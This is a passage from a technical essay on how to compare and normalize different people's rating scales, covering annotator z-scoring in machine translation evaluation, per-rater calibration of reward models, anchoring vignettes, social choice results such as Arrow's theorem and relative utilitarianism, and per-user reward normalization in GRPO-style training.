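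If z-scoring corrected only for annotators, removing one system from the data would leave the others in the same order. Knowles removed the lowest-ranked system and recomputed the rankings for each pair of languages. The order of the remaining systems changed in 18 of 25 rankings that used whole documents and in 4 of 21 that used separate sentences. Removing the best system changed the order in 17 of the document rankings and none of the sentence rankings. Many of these changes were small, such as two close systems swapping places.

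Larger changes are possible. The 2020 English-to-German data included both human and machine translations. Knowles divided the raw scores of the human translations by various numbers, to imitate worse translators, and left all other raw scores unchanged. The system AFRL was significantly better than the system PROMT_NMT when the divisor was 1.25, but significantly worse when it was 2. Knowles picked this case because it was dramatic, but it shows that the quality of other translations in the same batches can reverse the ranking of two systems.

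Recording which annotator gave each score would solve part of the problem. One of WMT's annotation tools recorded batches instead of people, so the z-scores corrected for the batch rather than the annotator. But Knowles notes that using one mean per annotator would help only if annotators also saw comparable mixtures of systems and documents.

### The same scale for everyone

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) explains why giving everyone the same clearly labelled scale does not solve the problem. People can still use the ends of a slider differently when those ends are marked 0 and 100.

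They add that z-scoring may not solve the problem, because annotators' scores may not follow a normal distribution. The conclusion is right, but this reason is weak. Ines's and Walter's scores could both be normally distributed under every row of the table above, and z-scoring would still get the exchange rate right in one row and wrong in another. Their point about rating scales with only a few options is stronger. If an annotator sees a bigger jump from 1 to 2 than from 2 to 3, z-scoring keeps the two jumps equal.

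Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take a condition from the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, who called it extremum equivalence. Everyone must agree on which outcome is best and which is worst, and everyone must assign the same utility to the best outcome and the same, lower utility to the worst. Together with the consistency conditions for choices among gambles, this is sufficient for averaging utilities across people.

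The condition works because a person's utility function has two free numbers, the zero point and the unit, and fixing its value at two outcomes determines both. One fixed point can't determine both numbers, which is why, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note, asking annotators to score everything relative to a single reference text is not enough in general. But the second part of the condition is itself an interpersonal comparison. Suppose Ines uses the chatbot for her work and Walter uses it to pass the time. Getting a flawless answer instead of gibberish may matter far more to her than to him, even though they agree that a flawless answer is best and gibberish is worst.

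Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think translation might satisfy the condition, because an evaluator can show annotators a correct translation and an incorrect one. In open-ended tasks such as storytelling or casual conversation, good outputs are too varied for everyone to share one best outcome. For these tasks, they proposed asking each annotator how likely he or she would be to prefer one system's output to another's. With GPT-3 models of different sizes, this method recovered all five of the preferences they expected, while averaging five-point ratings recovered two. The probabilities all run from 0 to 1 with the same meaning, but like other pairwise choices, they measure how often someone prefers a system, not how much that person cares.

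### Fitting a line to each rater

If a developer can't assume a common scale, they can try to estimate each rater's offset and slope. *PEBS* (Raj, June 2026), short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, proposes a way to do this for an existing reward model. Its main test used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100.

Raj first trained one reward model on everybody's pooled preferences. For each rater j, the method then fits a straight line from the model's reward to that person's scores:

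score = αⱼ × reward + βⱼ + noise

The slope αⱼ converts a unit of reward into points on that rater's scale, and the offset βⱼ is the score the rater gives a response with zero reward. Raters in the test had given between 6 and 144 scores each, and a line through six noisy points can be far off. PEBS therefore moves each estimate toward the population's:

shrunken estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × population estimate

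ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true offsets (or slopes) between raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate, which falls as they give more scores. If the true differences between raters are large, or this rater has given many scores, ω is close to 1 and the method gives most of the weight to the rater's own line.

For PRISM, Raj estimates that τ² is 115.7 for the offsets and that the noise has a standard deviation of 23.5. For a rater with six scores, V is about 23.5² / 6 = 92 and ω is 0.56. If that rater's own offset is 20 points below the population's, PEBS estimates it as about 11 points below. With fifty scores, ω is 0.91 and the estimate is 18 points below.

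Raj tested the method by predicting scores that it hadn't used for fitting, from 1,394 raters.

| Method | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model without calibration | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 |

The error here is the root mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones. PEBS reduces it by 8.58 percent compared with using one line for everybody. When Raj held out whole conversations instead of random scores, the reduction was 5.88 percent. Shrinkage makes unusual people, especially those with few ratings, look more ordinary than they are. PEBS helped 71.9 percent of raters and hurt the other 28.1 percent.

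The system correctly identified the response a rater preferred in 68.34 percent of pairs, both with one line for all raters and with PEBS. The accuracy was the same because applying an offset and a positive slope never changes the order of one rater's predicted scores. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, but this didn't change the accuracy on the test pairs.

On PRISM, most of the improvement comes from the offsets. Shrunken offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46 percent, and shrunken slopes alone reduced it by 0.74 percent. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses. So PEBS mostly captures Ines's tendency to give low numbers, which her past average would show without a reward model. On a second dataset, of harm ratings, offsets alone and slopes alone each made predictions worse,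 but together they reduced the error by 9.66 percent.

Raj presents the offsets and slopes as calibration, but they don't separate scale use from real differences. For example, Ben scored responses A, B and C at 20, 30 and 70. If the pooled reward ranks A above B above C, as Ana and Amy do, the best-fitting line through Ben's scores slopes downward because he likes what they don't, not because he uses the scale oddly. Someone whose tastes are unrelated to the pooled reward would get a slope near zero and look like a person who hardly uses the scale. Raj acknowledges that differences in slope on PRISM come mainly from differences in what raters value rather than noise in their ratings.

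The offsets have a similar ambiguity. In principle, fitting scores to the reward helps when raters see different items. If the reward model predicts low rewards for the answers Ines saw, her low scores fit the common line and she doesn't look strict. But Raj trained the model on choices between pairs of responses, with an extra term that keeps the rewards centred. A model can learn from such choices which of two answers to a question is better without learning that both are bad. If the chatbot answers all of Ines's questions badly, her offset will probably make her look strict.

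Even if a developer knew the exact line relating each user's reward to their scores, they would still have to choose how to combine users. Suppose each user has a separate reward function, and a change of default raises Ines's reward by 1 and lowers Walter's by 1.5. With slopes of 5 and 3, her predicted score rises by 5 and his falls by 4.5, so a developer who adds predicted scores makes the change. A developer who divides out the slopes first gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and keeps the old default. Both use the same lines and predict everyone's scores equally well, so testing their predictions can't show which method is right.

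Calibration can still affect training. When Raj relabelled preference pairs using the corrected rewards and trained new models on them, accuracy on raters the models hadn't seen rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. The gain is useful, but it is in agreement with each person's choices, which a developer can again measure one person at a time.

### Questions with the same answer for everyone

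To separate differences in how people use a scale from differences in what they experienced, a researcher needs them to rate something whose true level is the same for everyone. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. On average, the Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, even though Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election.

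The survey also asked everyone to use the same scale to rate several invented people, described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. In one, a man named Moses lacks clean drinking water, can't vote and suffers in silence because he thinks nobody in the government cares. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When King and colleagues compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the vignettes, the order of the two countries reversed.

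A simplified version of their method works for scores out of 100. Suppose a developer shows Ines and Walter the same two sample answers, one poor and one good. Write p and g for the scores a person gives them. If we call the level of the poor sample 0 and that of the good one 1, any other score y from the same person corresponds to a level of

(y − p) / (g − p).

If Ines gives the samples 10 and 40, her average of 30 corresponds to (30 − 10) / 30 = 0.67. If Walter gives them 70 and 95, his average of 91 corresponds to (91 − 70) / 25 = 0.84. Much of the gap between their averages came from how they use the scale, but Ines is still served somewhat worse than Walter. One of Walter's points now equals 1.2 of hers, compared with 1.67 under z-scoring.

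Suppose Ines had given the samples 50 and 90. Her average of 30 would correspond to (30 − 50) / 40 = −0.5, well below the poor sample, so the chatbot would be serving her very badly. Her ratings of her own conversations, and therefore her z-scores, are the same in both cases.

WMT has tried something similar. Knowles suggested having all annotators score a shared set of translations, then using each annotator's mean and standard deviation on that set to normalize the rest of their scores. If Rosa and Karl both averaged 60 on a shared set, with a standard deviation of 10, Rosa's 84 for the good model would become 2.4, Karl's 44 for the poor one would become −1.6, and the models would no longer tie. WMT collected such calibration sets in 2022, and *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) reports that annotators used the scale very differently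 even for the same translations. Differences in scale use are real and can be large, so a developer who ignored them would also be making a mistake.

### Do people see the common items alike?

King and colleagues' method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives the level in a vignette in the same way, apart from random error. If Ines thinks the good sample answer is wonderful and Walter thinks it is mediocre, then setting it to 1 for both is wrong. Vignette equivalence is close to Boutilier's condition, with two sample answers in place of the best and worst outcomes.

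The assumptions can fail. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both of them on people over fifty in eight African and Asian countries, using objective measures of mobility and cognition as a check. Both failed in comparisons between countries, although vignette equivalence held within some countries. Age, sex and education drove the failures. One possible reason, given in *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems*, is that people who have had a health problem may rate a description of it differently from people who haven't. Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing the descriptions carefully. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* uses vignettes that describe tiredness, pain and enjoyment of life without naming any disease, because earlier work suggested that general vignettes violate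 the assumptions less often.

Benjamin and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by adding calibration questions that have nothing to do with anybody's life. Alongside vignettes, they asked people to rate the darkness of a circle, the curviness of a line or the size of a region on an invented map, using the same 0–100 slider as for their happiness. They put 18 calibration questions to 3,358 online workers in the United States. Groups of respondents ranked the items in much the same order, and one group's average ratings were close to a straight-line function of another's, so an offset and a slope described the differences between groups fairly well.

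A person one standard deviation above average in offset gave scores about 7.9 points higher. Slopes mostly lay between 0.4 and 1.6, so some people spread their scores for the same items four times as widely as others. Scale use was fairly stable. When people answered again, typically seven weeks later, about half of the variation in offsets and nearly 90 percent of the variation in slopes had persisted.

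But the best calibration item for one assumption may be a poor choice for the other. Almost everyone sees the same circle, but people may not rate darkness the way they rate their lives. People's average ratings of the visual items had a correlation of only 0.12 with their average ratings of their own well-being, compared with 0.39 for vignettes. Benjamin and colleagues can't tell how much of the higher figure comes from vignettes being closer to the well-being questions and how much comes from people filling gaps in the stories with their own circumstances. They estimate that about three fifths of the variation in scale use carries over from one kind of question to another.

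Correcting for general scale use and random errors in the answers reduced the variance of well-being across people by more than half. Much of the apparent inequality therefore came from how people answered, but real differences remained. The correction barely changed the differences in life satisfaction between demographic groups, although it changed several differences in anxiety, because people's use of the scale differed more around the average anxiety score. A developer can't assume that a correction estimated on one sort of question carries over to another.

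Calibration questions also can't easily correct an individual's scores. Even with 18 questions about circles and invented people, the standard error of a person's slope was 0.27, while the estimated slopes had a standard deviation of only 0.38. Some of these noisy estimates will be close to zero, and dividing a score by one of them can produce an extreme result. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages, variances and correlations for the whole sample and advise against correcting each person's score. Someone normalizing chatbot feedback would need a correction for each user, and few users would answer 18 calibration questions.

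The straight-line model is an approximation. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found in experiments that people's use of scales departs only mildly from a straight line. It then re-estimated more than 40,000 results from over 80 economics papers on well-being, allowing for departures of that size. The results rarely changed on whether a factor raised or lowered well-being, but the size of one effect relative to another was unreliable. An exchange rate between Ines's points and Walter's is also a relative size, so it may be just as unreliable.

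For chatbot feedback, the hardest requirement is finding sample answers that everyone perceives alike. An answer with a wrong dosage may work, since Ines and Walter should both mark it down. A chatty answer wouldn't work, because Walter likes chattiness and Ines doesn't, and the formula would treat her low score as strictness. Asking for prices, as Whitfill and Slocum did, wouldn't avoid the problem, because a dollar may matter more to one rater than to the other. Benjamin and colleagues call their own corrected figure "common-scale" well-being rather than true well-being, because "true" would imply a moral standing that needs further philosophical assumptions.

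## What social choice theory says about normalizing utilities

Scores can't settle the exchange rate between people. Social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision, shows how far a developer can do without an exchange rate. Its test is whether a rule gives the same answer after every change to people's numbers that preserves their meaning. If nothing ties Ines's scale to Walter's, doubling Walter's figures preserves their meaning. Adding up raw utilities therefore fails the test, because that doubling reversed the choice between the terse and the chatty style.

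### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates Arrow's conditions for numerical utilities:

- The rule works whatever utilities people have.
- It ranks all the options, without cycles.
- If everyone prefers x to y, it puts x above y.
- Its ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
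- Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

With three or more options and at least two people, no rule based on rankings alone satisfies all five. Majority voting on each pair of options, for example, can produce cycles.

Cardinal utilities record that Ben prefers C to A by 50 points and Ana prefers A to C by 7, while rankings omit the sizes of these preferences. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this extra information doesn't help while each person's zero and unit remain arbitrary. Under independence, a rule ranking A and C can use only the two numbers each person gives those options. Changing a person's zero and unit can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order, so Ben's 20 and 70 could just as well be 85 and 92. Because the rule has to ignore such changes, it can use only the order of the two numbers, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

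Comparisons between people offer a way out, and fairly weak ones are enough.

| What the numbers mean | Changes that must not affect the result | A rule that meets all five conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Order only, no comparison between people | Any change that keeps each person's order | None |
| Cardinal, no comparison between people | a·W + b, with a and b separate for each person | None |
| Comparable levels | Any change that keeps the order, the same for everyone | Help the worst off |
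| Comparable units | a·W + b, with a the same for everyone | Add up utilities |
| Comparable zero | Any change that keeps each person's order and zero | Count the people below zero |

If Ana's, Amy's and Ben's raw scores had comparable levels, for instance, a developer could find the worst-off person under each response and pick the response where that person scores highest. Ben is always the worst off, with 20 under A, 30 under B and 70 under C, so the developer would pick C without having to weigh his 50 points against Ana's 7. The same rule applied to z-scores would pick B.

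### What response D does to A and C

The sum of z-scores passes the rescaling test, since Ben can't change his z-scores by doubling his scores. The sum also ranks every option without cycles, follows unanimous preferences and has no dictator, so it must violate independence by Sen's result.

For example, suppose there is also a response D, which Ana and Amy score at 10 and Ben at 40. All three prefer C to D, so no sensible developer would choose D.

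| | A | B | C | D | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 92 | 90 | 85 | 10 | 69.25 | 34.30 |
| Amy | 92 | 90 | 85 | 10 | 69.25 | 34.30 |
| Ben | 20 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 40 | 18.71 |
| Sum of raw scores | 204 | 210 | 240 | 60 | | |
| Sum of z-scores without D | 1.11 | 0.22 | −1.33 | | | |
| Sum of z-scores with D | 0.26 | 0.68 | 2.52 | −3.45 | | |

Adding D moves C from last place to an easy win and drops A from first place to below B, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. D raises Ana's and Amy's standard deviations from 2.94 to 34.30, so one of Ana's points, which used to offset 7.3 of Ben's, now offsets only 0.55.

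Strictly, Arrow's condition keeps the list of options fixed and varies people's opinions. The example also works this way. Suppose D stays on the list. If Ana and Amy score D at 84, A wins. If they lower that score to 10, C wins, although everyone's scores for A and C have not changed.

This is defensible. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) opens with a quotation arguing that independence must be dropped if comparisons between people rest on their preferences. To learn how strongly someone prefers one option to another, we must compare both "not only to each other but also to other alternatives". On this view, adding D gives the developer information about Ana's preferences. Her 7 points looked like a lot when they were the whole distance between her best and worst responses, but they are a small part of what she cares about. If that is right, though, the earlier verdict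 for A depended on which responses the developer happened to have collected, and a fifth response could overturn the new verdict too.

### Range normalization

Dhillon and Mertens's own rule rescales each person's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds them up. They call it relative utilitarianism. It is the sum of range-normalized utilities:

(u − worst) / (best − worst).

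For A, B and C, Ana's and Amy's utilities become 1, 0.71 and 0, and Ben's become 0, 0.2 and 1. The totals are 2, 1.63 and 1, so A wins. Adding D widens Ana's and Amy's range from 7 to 82 points, and C then wins with 2.83. This rule therefore also violates independence.

Supporters of normalizing utilities derive it from general principles, starting with a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem shows that if individuals and society all choose among gambles consistently, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and society follows unanimous preferences, then society must be maximizing a weighted sum of people's utilities. It doesn't determine the weights. Dhillon and Mertens determine them using weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, chiefly an independence condition that, unlike Arrow's, lets society respond to the intensity of preferences.

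Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler version. They ask how much of a chance of one person's best option, in place of that person's worst, it takes to make up for an equal chance that another person loses. This exchange rate must equal 1 for every pair of people if three conditions hold:

- The rate between two people depends only on the preferences of those two. This rules out extra weight for someone whose tastes are unusual.
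- The rate doesn't change when people change their minds about a redundant option, meaning one that everybody considers equivalent to some gamble among the others.
- The rule treats everyone symmetrically.

The proof needs at least three people, more than six times as many options as people, and some restrictions on their preferences. Börgers and Choo also say they are describing how a planner might choose, not recommending it.

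Z-scoring violates the condition about redundant options. If everyone regards a response E as equivalent to a coin toss between A and C, E can't be anyone's new best or worst, so adding it changes the standard deviations but not the ranges. D isn't redundant, because no gamble among A, B and C is as bad for Ana as D is, so the condition allows D to change her weight.

These proofs start without any comparison between people but end with one. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, thought that all the conditions contribute to that comparison, but that symmetry contributes the most because it rules out different scales for different people. (Börgers and Choo later found errors in the version published in 1998.) Symmetry can't fully explain the comparison, because z-scoring is also symmetric, in that swapping Ana's scores with Ben's leaves the result the same,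 but it sets a different exchange rate.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, make the comparison between people explicit. They measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another by the difference between their range-normalized utilities. If two people's preferences conflict with equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, society should be indifferent too. Suppose Amy leaves and only Ana and Ben remain. Moving from A to C takes Ana from 1 to 0 and Ben from 0 to 1, so the developer should be indifferent between A and C. Karni and Weymark call this a normative judgment and accept that it treats people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". The axioms show what else a developer must accept along with this comparison, but the developer still has to make it.

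### Is there only one way to compare?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that the same rule, which economists also call the zero-one rule, can be derived without appealing to fairness. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) examines the theory that a person's well-being consists in the satisfaction of their preferences. If a person's utilities have an upper and a lower bound, someone at the top has all their preferences satisfied, and someone at the bottom has none satisfied. Claiming that one person's bottom is lower than another's would require some quantity other than preference satisfaction, which the theory doesn't allow. So under this theory, everyone at the bottom is equally badly off, everyone at the top is equally well off, and the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare the people in between.

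This rule covers everything a person has ever conceived of, not only the options on offer, so it doesn't support giving A a 1 and C a 0 just because they are Ana's favourite and least favourite of three responses. It also has the odd result that people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the related problem of whether a modest person eating cheap food is really as well off as somebody whom only caviar satisfies. Hausman agreed that such comparisons are implausible and concluded that well-being isn't preference satisfaction. His argument can therefore support range normalization only for people who accept the preference-satisfaction theory he wanted to refute.

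In a critical note with the same title, Weintraub disputes Hausman's claim that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, also rejects that claim, on the grounds that other normalizations exist. That reply seems insufficient to me as it stands, since Hausman could ask what another normalization measures when it gives two fully satisfied people different scores.

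Sen had a different objection to the rule, and it applies when people defend it as fair. Other rules are just as symmetric. One could give the worst option 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1, which amounts to equalizing the distance between the mean and the worst option. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why one shouldn't equalize the distance between the mean and the best option instead. Here is how many of Ben's points one of Ana's offsets under six such rules:

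| What the rule makes equal | With A, B and C | With D added |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 7.1 | 0.61 |
| Standard deviation | 7.3 | 0.55 |
| Best minus mean | 10.0 | 1.32 |
| Mean minus worst | 5.0 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the median | 7.1 | 0.69 |
| Average difference between two options | 7.1 | 0.64 |

With Amy included, all six rules choose A from the first three responses and C once D is added. Without Amy, the rules disagree about the first three. Equalizing the distance from the mean to the worst option selects C, and equalizing the distance from the best option to the mean selects A. Z-scoring narrowly selects A, and the other three rules leave A and C tied. All six treat Ana and Ben symmetrically, so the developer can't use symmetry to choose among them.

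### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think there is a principled way to choose a normalization. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and has to combine the theories' verdicts, but the mathematics is the same for combining different people's utilities. Under their principle of equal say, theories in which the person has equal confidence should have equal influence over decisions. This is vague at first, and they use examples to narrow it down.

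Two of the rules fail immediately because they can give a person a different weight when her preferences are reversed. If Ana reversed her preferences and kept all the gaps the same, the distance from her best option to her mean would grow from 3 to 4, and her weight would fall by a quarter. It is hard to see why liking the opposite things should reduce her influence.

Range normalization passes that test but has trouble with two other kinds of theory. A bipolar theory puts nearly every option into one of two groups, such as permitted and forbidden. An outlier theory rates most options about the same and a few as extremely good or bad. In the paper's example, Sophie has 1 percent confidence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99 percent in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and Sophie could save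 her family by lying. Range normalization makes the difference between lying and telling the truth under the first theory equal to the difference between those extremes under the second, so Sophie must tell the truth.

The same can happen with raters. Suppose Vera gives half of 100 responses a 0 and the other half 100. Otto gives one response 0 and one 100, and splits the rest evenly between 45 and 55. They have the same range, so range normalization doesn't change the relative size of their score differences. If two responses get each rater's two most common scores, the gap is 100 points for Vera and 10 for Otto, so Vera's preference counts ten times as much. Z-scoring changes these gaps to 2.00 and 1.16, because Vera's standard deviation is 50 and Otto's is only 8.6. This gives Otto more weight relative to Vera, and whether he should have it is a moral question.

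Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two formal arguments for variance normalization. The first is that z-scoring puts everyone at the same distance from indifference, if distance is measured in a straight line. If distance is instead the sum of the differences on each option, the same argument supports equalizing the average distance from the median. If distance is the largest single difference, the argument supports range normalization. Straight-line distance has the advantage of treating all directions alike, but they admit that it is not obviously the correct measure here. A developer who prefers another measure can't use this argument to justify z-scoring.

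The second argument comes from the theory of voting power. If we know nothing about what the others want and give one person a tiny amount of extra weight, the group's ranking of options x and y reverses only if the group was already close to a tie. The chance of a reversal is proportional to |u(x) − u(y)|, where u is the person's normalized utility. Giving everyone the same chance of changing the ranking therefore means equalizing people's average difference in normalized utility between two options.

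But people also care how much they gain when they are decisive. The gain is another factor of |u(x) − u(y)|, so the expected gain is proportional to the average of

(u(x) − u(y))²,

which is twice the variance when x and y are independent draws. Equal expected gains then require equal variances, and z-scoring provides them.

The weakest premise is that this gain should be measured in normalized utilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say this "does not sound like a strong constraint", but it makes a large difference. If raw points were comparable between people and we wanted to equalize everyone's expected gain in raw points, a person's weight would affect their chance of being decisive but not the size of their gain. We would then have to divide by the variance instead of the standard deviation, and one of Ana's points would offset about 54 of Ben's. The argument leads to z-scoring only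 if normalized gains are what we should equalize, and that is already a comparison between people.

The assumption of ignorance, that every option is equally likely to appeal to other people, is also doubtful for chatbot users. Most of them dislike false or garbled answers, and some, like Ana and Amy, agree about everything.

### One decision or all of them

A narrow normalization rescales people's utilities separately for each decision, using only the options on offer, while a broad one sets each person's scale once, from all the decisions that might come up. Normalizing scores within each prompt is narrow, and normalizing over a user's whole history is closer to broad.

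Narrow normalization can produce cyclic rankings, such as X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with three theories, which we can replace with three groups of users choosing between responses X, Y and Z.

| Share of users | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 percent | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 percent | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With only two responses, everyone's z-scores are 1 and −1, so summing them amounts to a majority vote. Y beats X by 70 percent to 30, Z beats Y by 70 to 30, and X beats Z by 60 to 40. Because these results form a cycle, a developer who tests each new default against the current one could keep replacing the default forever. Range normalization and every other narrow rule based on such statistics have the same problem, because they also reduce to a majority vote when there are two options. If the developer instead sets each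 group's scale once from all three responses, the averages before centring are 0.9 for X, 1.0 for Y and 1.1 for Z, and there is no cycle.

Narrow normalization also treats every decision as equally important to everyone. Ana may care a lot about medical answers and hardly at all about greetings. A broad scale keeps that difference, but if the developer normalizes each decision separately, her preference between two greetings counts as much as her preference between two diagnoses.

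Its drawback is that the developer has to know how a response compares with everything else a person might have to judge. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they want a standard for what is right, but a developer needs a usable procedure.

A broad scale also depends on how much weight each possible option gets in the variance. Mathematicians call these weights a measure over the options. Suppose A, B and C are equally common among rated responses and D makes up a share q. Ana's variance is then (1 − q)(8.67 + 6241q) and Ben's is (1 − q) × 466.67. C overtakes A once q exceeds about 0.45 percent, so the developer's default changes if one rated response in 200 is as bad as D.

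Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's prior probabilities, held before seeing any evidence, so that the scale doesn't shift whenever the decision-maker learns something. They say comparisons between people require everyone to share the same prior probabilities. Real rating histories don't meet this condition because each user's history contains different responses, as Rosa's and Karl's did.

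The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which presents the same joint work, is more favourable to range normalization. Adding copies of an existing option changes the variance but never the best or the worst option. Range normalization also gives the same result when the developer splits one situation into two that differ only in a detail nobody cares about, such as the colour of the ink on a proposal, while variance normalization may not. But the range depends entirely on the two most extreme options, however rare they are, and a sample of responses can easily miss the worst one. One commenter on the post points out that listing all possible actions is often impractical, and that some form of variance is probably easiest to estimate from a sample.

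### When wrong weights average out

These rules don't have to get each person's weight right if the errors cancel. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato (2013) assumes that people's utilities have a true but unknown exchange rate. Person i's true utility is cᵢ·uᵢ, where uᵢ is the utility on the scale the developer uses and cᵢ is an unknown conversion factor. If the factors are independent of one another, have the same average and don't vary too much, then in a large enough population the option with the highest sum of uᵢ is almost certainly close to the true best. Pivato applies this to range normalization, where cᵢ is how much person i cares about getting their own best option instead of their worst.

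The population may have to be very large. In Pivato's example, which also allows for errors in the utilities, 600,000 voters are enough to come within about 1 percent of the full range with 99 percent probability. For range-normalized utilities without errors, and conversion factors with a mean and variance of 1, the formula requires 16,000 people to come within a tenth of the scale with 95 percent probability. This bound is cautious, so fewer people might be enough, but PRISM had only 1,500 raters.

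The more serious condition is that the factors have the same average regardless of which option people prefer. If users who prefer C care more about the choice than users who prefer A, as Ben's raw scores would suggest if taken at face value, the errors are all in the same direction, and adding more users makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

### Incentives to exaggerate

People may also change their scores once they know how the developer will use them. Pivato notes that strategic voters exaggerate, and calls rescaling everyone's scores to the same range a partial solution. Rescaling stops Ben from gaining influence by doubling all his numbers, but he can still change the scores of the options that fall between his best and worst.

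To see what pays, suppose Ana gives option j a vote vⱼ, which the developer adds to everyone else's. Her votes matter only when two options are nearly tied for first place. The chance that they tip the result from option k to option j is proportional to vⱼ − vₖ, and this gains her uⱼ − uₖ. If she considers every pair equally likely to be nearly tied, her expected gain is proportional to

Σ (uⱼ − uₖ)(vⱼ − vₖ) = n · Σ (uⱼ − m)vⱼ,

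where the first sum covers every pair, the second covers the n options, and m is the mean of her true utilities.

With a fixed range, each vote can be anywhere from 0 to 1. A voter's expected gain rises with vⱼ when uⱼ is above her mean and falls when it is below, so her best vote is 1 for everything above the mean and 0 for everything below. Ana votes 1, 1 and 0, and Ben votes 0, 0 and 1. Their votes leave out their finer opinions about B, and A and B tie when Amy votes like Ana. *Preference intensity representation* proves that, in large elections, two rules that add up votes are strategically equivalent if they have the same extremal ballots, meaning those that aren't a form of abstention or a mixture of other ballots. On a 0-to-1 scale the extremal ballots contain only 0s and 1s, so a fine-grained slider works like a list of approvals. The result doesn't hold for small electorates.

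With a fixed sum of squares, exaggeration stops paying. The developer requires Σ(vⱼ − v̄)² = n, where v̄ is the mean of Ana's votes, which is the condition that z-scores satisfy. Subtracting v̄ from every vote leaves her expected gain the same, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ (uⱼ − m)(vⱼ − v̄) ≤ √Σ(uⱼ − m)² · √Σ(vⱼ − v̄)².

The right-hand side is fixed, because Ana can't change her true utilities and the developer has set the sum of squares. The two sides are equal only if vⱼ − v̄ is a positive multiple of uⱼ − m. Her best vote is proportional to her true utilities, measured from their mean, so she can't do better than reporting honestly. If she raises her vote for B, she has to move her other votes closer together to keep the sum of squares the same.

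This holds if her votes are small compared with her uncertainty about everyone else's total, if she wants to maximize her expected utility from this one choice, and if every pair of options is equally likely to be nearly tied. D breaks the last condition because everyone prefers C to it, so it will never be close to winning. Ana's honest 10 for D therefore uses up most of her sum of squares on a comparison that can't affect the result. If she and Amy both report 84 for D, A wins instead of C. If Ana knows the others' scores, she can get the same result alone by reporting 100 for A, 0 for C, and 50 for B and D, which puts A ahead of C by 1.01 to 0.65.

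## Training methods that normalize rewards per user

A training algorithm, like a voting rule, can set a new scale for each decision or keep one scale for each person. GRPO, which z-scores the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, sets a new one for every prompt. Each response gets an advantage of

Â = (R − μ_G) / σ_G,

where R is the response's reward, and μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group of responses.

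Wang and colleagues, who work at Apple, keep a longer-lasting scale. Their Personalized GRPO sorts users into clusters with similar preferences and uses

Ã = (R − μ_p) / σ_p,

where μ_p and σ_p are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards that cluster p has produced so far in training. A cluster can also be a single user. The program updates a count, a mean and a sum of squared deviations after every response, so it doesn't have to store old rewards.

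Wang and colleagues normalize rewards per user because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Users who want concise answers may reward nearly everything highly, while users who want very technical ones may seldom be satisfied. They argue that GRPO ignores this difference, and they want a moderate reward from a user who is hard to satisfy to count as much as a high reward from one who is easy to satisfy.

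### What the new advantage changes

The paper splits the new advantage into two parts:

Ã = (σ_G / σ_p) · Â + (μ_G − μ_p) / σ_p.

The part containing Â is GRPO's advantage, rescaled. The rest is an offset shared by every response in the group, and it is positive when the group scored above the cluster's past average.

The offset has little effect on the average update. A model's probabilities must sum to one, so it can't make every response more probable at once. If all responses get the same advantage, their updates cancel out on average over the responses the model might sample. The cancellation is not quite complete here because μ_G includes each response's own reward. In a group of G responses, the offset supplies 1/G of the expected update (one eighth for eight responses), and the rescaled part supplies the rest, in the same direction. Otherwise, the offset mainly changes how noisy the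 individual updates are.

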